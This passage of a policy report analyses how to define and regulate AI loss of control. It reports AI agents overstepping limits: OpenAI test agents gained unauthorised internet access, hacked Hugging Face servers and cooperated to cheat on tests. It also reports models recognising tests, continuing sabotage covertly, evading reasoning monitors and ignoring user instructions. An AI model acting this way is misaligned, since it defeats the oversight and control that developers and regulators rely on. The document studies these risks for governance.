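| Apollo's taxonomy | No, only a deviation | Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests damage near $1.4 billion |

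Stix and colleagues would probably reject the "yes" under the EU Code. They note that the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and they doubt that it was meant to cover small failures. The Code also defines a risk rather than an event, so a regulator could treat the breach as evidence of the risk without deciding that OpenAI had lost control.

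"Deviation" fits the breach awkwardly, because deviations are supposed to be relatively easy to contain, and OpenAI did not begin containing the agents until 12 days after they first gained access to the internet. The harm may have stayed low mainly because the agents were trying to get test answers rather than do damage. They also gained access that nobody had given them, which is one of Apollo's two routes to a state of vulnerability.

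The breach has made one judgement in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* out of date. In February, the report's experts thought that agents could not yet operate autonomously for long enough to cause loss of control, because they lost track of long tasks. But in July, agents kept up a joint effort for days by passing their work to one another.

### Alarms that come too often or too late

A low threshold could have prevented the breach. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had internet access they were not allowed. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to the test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. If OpenAI had treated either event as a loss of control, it might have halted the tests two to six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early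 signals could have led to a faster response.

But the same threshold would cover many other events. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that deleted a database after its user had told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent that made a purchase when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. Anthropic and Meta said after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If a company's agents did a million tasks a day and ignored an instruction in one of every 10,000, the company would have 100 incidents a day to investigate. Staff who found nothing serious in the first few thousand would probably check later ones less carefully.

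If the threshold is high, it may be crossed too late for anyone to act. If only human extinction counted, nobody would be left to respond. A threshold at irrecoverable loss is not much better. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* offers no response plan for such cases because no response could work. It recommends preventing them, for example by giving people a physical means of shutting down energy infrastructure. A threshold at "extremely costly" recovery leaves time to act, but an authority may not know how costly recovery is until it has tried.

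One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. If so, an authority using the definition in either edition of the international report would not have raised an alarm at the last warning.

The right threshold for declaring control lost depends on what response the declaration triggers. A response is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than the cost of responding divided by the harm it would prevent. If pausing a test costs $100,000 and would prevent a $10 million breach, pausing is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Disconnecting a country's networks might cost $10 billion, so at a 1% probability it would be worthwhile only to prevent more than $1 trillion of harm.

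Some proposals therefore use grades. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels that start at 0, for normal operation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* has three classes of response to a hostile system, from closer monitoring to shutting down power supplies. Each grade still needs its own threshold, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

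Grades also depend on someone recognising that a case has become more serious. On 5 July, OpenAI found that the agents had taken over the software on one of its internal servers, which their activity had crashed. Staff took the server offline and tightened its security, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents had been working together. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

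## Whether loss of control can be detected in advance

To prevent a loss of control, an authority needs evidence about how a system would behave in situations that have not yet occurred. This makes controllability harder to measure than capability.

A single success can show that a model is able to do something, such as find serious software flaws, at least some of the time. But a model that has obeyed one shutdown command may not obey the next, which might come halfway through a long task or from a different operator. To show that people can control a system, an evaluator has to rule out failures in every situation the system will meet, including some that nobody has thought of.

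Evaluators can largely avoid this problem while models are weak. A model that loses track of its work after an hour cannot carry out a week-long plan, whatever it is inclined to do. Anthropic's voluntary rules for catastrophic risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), allow early arguments for safety to rely heavily on such limits. As models improve, this argument stops working, and evaluators have to show that a model would not misuse its abilities or that somebody would catch it in time.

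### What 1,000 clean tests show

A clean test record only limits how high a model's true failure rate can be. If an evaluator gives a model 1,000 independent opportunities to resist a shutdown command and it never does, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3% per run, because a higher rate would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. A company that ran the model a million times could still see about 3,000 failures.

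The true number might be zero, but 1,000 tests cannot show that. With no failures in n tests, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit per run | Failures this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

These limits assume that the tests resemble real use. Suppose a model fails only in a situation that comes up once in 100,000 runs. There is a 99% chance that 1,000 ordinary tests would miss it, yet it would come up about ten times in a million runs. Evaluators can create rare situations on purpose, but only those they have thought of.

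The runs may not be independent either. The agents that broke into Hugging Face helped one another cheat, so one agent's discovery could affect hundreds of other runs. A low average failure rate would then offer little reassurance, because the failures could all happen on the same day.

### Models that recognise tests

Tests differ even more from real use if the model can recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) discusses the evidence for this in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected cyber defenders. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the model privately considered the possibility that it was being tested.

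If those 29% of tests gave no information about ordinary behaviour, 1,000 clean tests would count as only 710, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise modestly, from 0.3% to 0.42%. But the suspicion was most common in the scenarios that matter most for control, such as shutdown resistance and tasks with high autonomy. If a model suspected 90 out of 100 shutdown tests, only ten would be informative, and ten clean results are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

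This way of counting is pessimistic because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else. The 29% figure measures suspicion, so evaluators would need separate evidence that suspicion changed the model's behavior.

Other results suggest that Mythos Preview's behaviour depended heavily on its circumstances. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model did not start sabotage unprompted. When testers started it partway through a task where sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors did, mostly covertly. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before giving it to more of its staff, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

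Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic described the final model as "greatly improved". It also called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. These claims are compatible because a model that fails at half its predecessor's rate, but does four times as many important tasks, will have twice as many failures.

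OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra are harder to interpret. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But the system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The lower count of improper actions could mean either that the model behaves better or that it recognises more of the tests.

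Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should keep testing before release but rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and regularly renewing permission to run them. Monitoring models in use avoids the problem that tests may not resemble real tasks. If a company let a model do 100,000 real tasks with limited permissions and saw no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate would apply to tasks of that kind. The limit would not apply once the company gave the model wider permissions, and it could be too low if monitors missed some failures.

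### What companies measure instead

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for how far AI automates AI research. The speed of research is easier to measure than control. It also affects control, because faster research leaves people less time to notice a problem before the next model arrives and may make the evidence about risk less reliable. Anthropic warns that once research has accelerated, AI systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and a deceptive system could manipulate the results.

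The companies differ more in how they treat the ability to undermine control. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. AI self-improvement is one of these dangers, but according to The Decoder, self-replication and bypassing safeguards are only "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) adds preventing shutdown to the list. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) has thresholds for both AI research and the ability to undermine control.

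| Company and subject | Threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, a risk report with outside review |
| Anthropic, control | A heavily used system with wide access could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | A published account of the system's abilities, its tendencies and how the company monitors it |
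| OpenAI, AI research (High) | Has the effect of giving each researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, AI research (Critical) | Equals a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI, control | None | More research on threats and tests |
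| Google DeepMind, AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could automate any Google team that improves AI | Stronger security and a review of the case for safety |
| Google DeepMind, control | Understands its situation and can act unnoticed well enough that the company cannot rule out its undermining human control | Automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |

The control thresholds at Anthropic and Google DeepMind resemble the "defeatable control" reading, because they concern what a system could do rather than what it has done.

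Anthropic's policy defines a doubling of the pace of progress as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so "effective" scale grows by a factor of 9. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to apply. In July 2026 it revised the wording so that the threshold is not crossed if AI makes progress much faster than it would be without AI but the overall pace stays constant or slows, because the trend might continue. AI could therefore do most of the company's research without crossing the second version of the threshold, as long as something else, such as a shortage of easy discoveries, slowed progress by the same amount.

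The consequences have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now promises to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, but it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

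OpenAI has already applied its Critical level to another danger, cyber capability. It first announced that it could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities. It then designated the model Critical in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

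### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, the company estimated that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't affect how safe a model is, but it could decide whether the threshold applied under this policy.

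METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR published the review on 5 November alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied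 free use of its models for the work.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

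An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above 2, so it doesn't show whether progress has doubled. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, though METR was free to disclose the redactions.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the threshold in its prospectus. Its statements changed within about two weeks.

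| Date (2026) | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| 10 November | The company had met the threshold |

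Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November, Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because it applies on the condition that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling.

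Relying on expectations gives earlier warning than a benchmark trend, which shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic had admitted that it did not notice one acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders cannot check the decision, because Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's report, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

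Anthropic may have found it easier to declare that the threshold had been crossed because the consequences are weak. Crossing it commits the company to security projects, more monitoring and outside review, but the company can keep developing models. If crossing it had required a halt to development, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for observed results before making the declaration. Similarly, the payments in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may have discouraged a clear definition of AGI.

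### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold on observed progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she also estimates how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 a year. To reach a combined factor of 81 with the same growth in computing power, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 27, or three normal years of progress in one. Cotra allows for two to three times the normal rate. She assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If only labour increases, it has to increase by the square of the acceleration, a factor of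 4 to 9. Because researchers also use up the easy discoveries faster, she guesses that the present figure is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

She calls the estimate very uncertain, and staff reports are weak evidence for it. In July, METR (2026) listed reasons why the amount of code researchers produce could exaggerate their progress, including that AI writes longer code and that much of the extra code is barely useful. But if the estimate is even roughly right, people who review research for safety would have a tenth as much time for each result, unless the company relied on AI to review the AI's work too.

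### A different answer from Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

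The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an engineer who used to make one change a day and now directs AI to make ten is still needed for every change. The steady index is better evidence because it measures results.

The companies may have had different experiences. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers is consistent with Anthropic having sped up while some competitors did not. But the difference could also come from the two indexes, or from how each company separates AI's contribution from that of computing power. Google DeepMind's own account later changed. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

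### Warning levels based on incidents

The Institute for Security and Technology proposes watching directly for signs of loss of control. It borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which list the events that would precede an attack and then look for them. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning level depends on where and how often these appear.

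| Level | What observers have found |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

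An authority can count the seven indicators without first proving how a model would behave in every situation. The institute reports that all seven have appeared in experiments and in real use, which would put the world at level 2 or higher.

The Hugging Face breach shows how hard the levels are to apply. The agents were in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but they broke into another company's servers, and measurable harm is a condition for level 4. The institute's summary is unclear on whether a case must meet all the conditions for level 4 or only one. The levels also depend on reporting, so a company that monitors its agents closely may look more dangerous because it finds more incidents.

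The method works best if control fails gradually, which the institute considers most likely. But if a model behaved well until it had enough access to resist correction, the world could go directly from level 2 to level 5.

### The missing metrics

In June 2026 the institute examined OpenAI's proposal for a federal law on frontier AI, under which the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, found no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, although both are central to the proposal. No one can enforce a duty to monitor either one until there is a way to measure it.

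OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods together with the companies. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise but warns that whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement also defines what counts as dangerous. She wants the methods to be published and independently validated, and a public body to make the final decision on their content.

METR's assessment five months later showed that outsiders could estimate acceleration at one company, within a wide range and with the company's cooperation. It did not measure whether people could still control the company's models.

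### Putting the burden of proof on developers

If nobody can measure control well, a rule has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under OpenAI's June proposal, CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and a developer could proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule would therefore give less protection if CAISI had less capacity to evaluate models. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead to a time-limited extension. Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

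By the end of November, OpenAI had moved towards making developers responsible for showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limits on superintelligence in its *People must remain in control of the future* would require them to do this before each step up in capability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would be how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified where the thresholds would be or what would count as passing. To help judge when a model reaches a threshold, it suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity may help compare capabilities, but it does not measure whether people can stop a model.

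The best argument for this arrangement is that it gives developers an incentive to investigate the risks. They have the models, the data and most of the experts, so they can usually reduce the uncertainty more easily than anyone else. When a developer has to prove that its model is safe, every missing test delays the release. It would benefit from not looking too closely if an authority had to prove the model dangerous instead.

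The main objection is that a developer may be unable to meet the burden. If a law required 95% confidence in fewer than one failure per million runs, a developer would need to run about three million tests without a failure. At $10 each, these would cost $30 million, and tests that take an agent several hours would cost far more. Only large companies could afford this. The results would also be weak evidence if the model recognised the tests, because it might behave differently in real use.

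A graduated burden of proof would be easier to meet. A developer could give a model limited permissions after modest testing and extend them as evidence from monitored use accumulated. Only access to things like power grids or the training of other models would require the strictest proof. The standard could also combine several kinds of evidence, as Anthropic recommends for the industry: limits on what a model can do, restrictions on its access, monitoring, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive. None of these would be conclusive alone, and a model that learned to deceive its testers could weaken more than one at once.

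Someone independent also needs to judge whether a burden of proof has been met. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. But under Anthropic's policy, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, so METR could not make the company act on its published objection.

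## Laws that treat loss of control as a risk to manage and report

Most laws on advanced AI use training compute to decide which models and developers they cover, so they do not have to measure control. Loss of control appears in these laws as one of several risks that covered developers must assess, or as an incident they must report.

This design is practical because a company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model knows it has duties, even if nobody agrees on what losing control of the model would mean. But the law may not cover a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold, or an alarming event that doesn't fit its description of an incident.

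### The EU's presumption and its Code of Practice

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk, for example because of its benchmark results or number of users.

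Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The article that imposes these duties does not mention loss of control, but the Code of Practice lists it as one of four risks that signatories must analyse for every covered model, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

A signatory has to describe how control might fail, test the model for relevant abilities and tendencies, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the result with criteria it set in advance, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It also has to send its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. As in the "unproven control" reading, the developer has to supply the evidence, but here it also chooses the standard.

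The Code has no separate deadline for reporting a loss of control. The deadline depends on the consequences: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own parameters out of the company), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that does not sign must show some other way of complying with the Act. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine these developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

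### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text on CounselStack, a legal research site, it covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must address the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight.

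Loss of control appears twice in the definitions. "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is one way a model can pose a catastrophic risk, provided that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Loss of control is also a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days, but only if it causes "death or bodily injury" to at least one person.

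SB 53 treats stolen models the same way. The theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident under that heading only if someone is hurt.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. This duty applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. So if nobody is hurt, California may require a report about a model that lies to its monitors but not about one that openly ignores them.

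New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, a model acting on its own without a user's request would have counted as an incident if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. That version also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that removed this bar and brought the act close to SB 53. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than SB 53, at 72 hours.

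Illinois's SB 315 belongs to the same group. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, a sponsor of the federal FRONTIER Act, lists SB 315, SB 53 and RAISE as closely related frontier safety laws that the bill is meant to displace.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. Much of its wording comes from SB 53, including the figure of 10^26 and the definition of catastrophic risk, but it adds outside verification and a power to stop models. Each of its three tiers adds to the duties of the one below.

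| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; yearly independent audit; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
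| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The bill's list of critical safety incidents includes "loss of control of such model", with no mention of injury. It also drops the injury condition for stolen parameters. A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

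If the verification organisation determines that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Safeguards are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier estimates a one in 1,000 chance that a model will escape and cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a model with $5 billion of expected benefits could pass without anyone having to show that people could reliably shut it down.

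The bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, either after a referral or on the government's own initiative. A provisional order could take effect based on a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days, renewable on a new finding. If a developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of showing that the evidence supported the order, but the developer would usually have to obey it in the meantime.

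The Secretary's power may be wider than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act because a serious risk exists today, even if the harm might be years away. A developer would no doubt ask a court to read "imminent" more strictly.

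The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The White House had recently clamped down on new OpenAI and Anthropic models over security concerns, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

### What would happen to state laws

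The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt SB 53, which is already in force. The sponsors indicate in their summary that they mean to displace it, but a court would start with the bill's text.

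A June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill sets no end date.

California would lose its own incident rule but could gain better information, because state attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports, which would cover losses of control that caused no injury. They could also sue developers that failed to file these reports. States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers, as well as laws on protecting children and on how businesses use AI.

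The FRONTIER Act's effect on two newer California laws is harder to predict. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. They set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Act blocks obligations on developers, so California could perhaps keep certifying evaluators but not require developers to hire them.

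### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, starts from the ability to shut a model down. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to do any of these things after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

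- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples, none of which requires harm to occur, include an AI changing its own safety restrictions, subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to its own parameters.

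This definition is very broad. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that its agents had submitted a false homicide tip in Philadelphia and tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Either incident could count as a loss-of-control scenario if it happened outside testing. The bill limits the consequences of such a broad definition by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident. For a false tip, that might mean suspending one account.

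A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The two bills would let the government act in different circumstances. If a model in ordinary use disabled one of its monitors, Homeland Security could issue an order under the Kill Switch Act because a covered incident had occurred, even if engineers restored the monitor the same afternoon. The Secretary of Commerce could not act under the FRONTIER Act without evidence of a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If tests showed that an unreleased model could evade every safeguard and attack a power grid, the Secretary could stop its development, but Homeland Security could not act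 until an incident occurred outside a test.

Homeland Security would also have to consider, when writing the rules under the Kill Switch Act, the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move customers to a backup system or an earlier model. This partly addresses the problem of a working off switch that nobody dares to use. It would not help with copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines, which the developer cannot switch off.

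Anthropic has drafted a bill with a weaker power to stop models. Under the version Politico published in October, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. It could do so only if the model was likely, in the near future, to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic promised to reconsider the thresholds.

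Neither House bill has become law. As of early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on that bill since its referral to two committees in July. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

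### The rules compared

| Law or bill | Who is covered | Wording on loss of control | Must harm occur before a report is due? | Deadline | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Usually, though a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | 2 to 15 days, depending on the consequences | European Commission |
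| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, except for some deception | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Nobody, under this law |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of models above 10^26 | Close to SB 53 | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | Nobody, under this law |
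| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10^26, in three tiers | "Loss of control", with no definition | No | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Secretary of Commerce, if there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI that took over $100 million of computing to develop | AI pursues an unintended goal outside testing | No | 15 days | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |

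Even where a state law gives nobody the power to stop a model, a court might do so on other grounds. Lau and colleagues report that Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

### Reporting an escape from a test

Suppose a company is testing how well a new model can hack. The model escapes its isolated environment, breaks into another firm's servers and copies private code, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Engineers notice four days later and shut it down. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $3 million. The company and the model meet the size thresholds of every law in the table.

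In California, the company would probably not have to report the escape. The loss of control injured nobody, and the damage was far below the level of a catastrophic risk. The company would have to report only if the model had deceived it to get past its controls and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for evaluations meant to elicit deception might not apply. The result would be much the same in New York, but with a shorter reporting deadline.

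Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would have to report the escape within 72 hours if it counted as a loss of control. The company could dispute that it did, because the bill does not define the term. It could cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which defines loss of control as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and argue that the escape does not qualify because an engineer regained control with one command. But the bill clearly covers some incidents before a model's release, because it calls for each report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

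In the EU, a signatory of the Code would have five days to report the break-in if it was a serious cybersecurity breach. The company might reply that the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. This argument would be strongest for a research model the company never meant to release.

The Kill Switch Act might not require a report of the OpenAI breach, because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" from both covered incidents and loss-of-control scenarios. The government could argue that the test ended when the model left the controlled environment, but the bill does not settle this. The exclusion makes sense for a model that misbehaves inside a sealed test, since tests are meant to find such behaviour, but much less sense once the model reaches somebody else's servers. Lieu cited the breach as a reason for the bill, according to Politico,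 yet the bill's text is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed its role.

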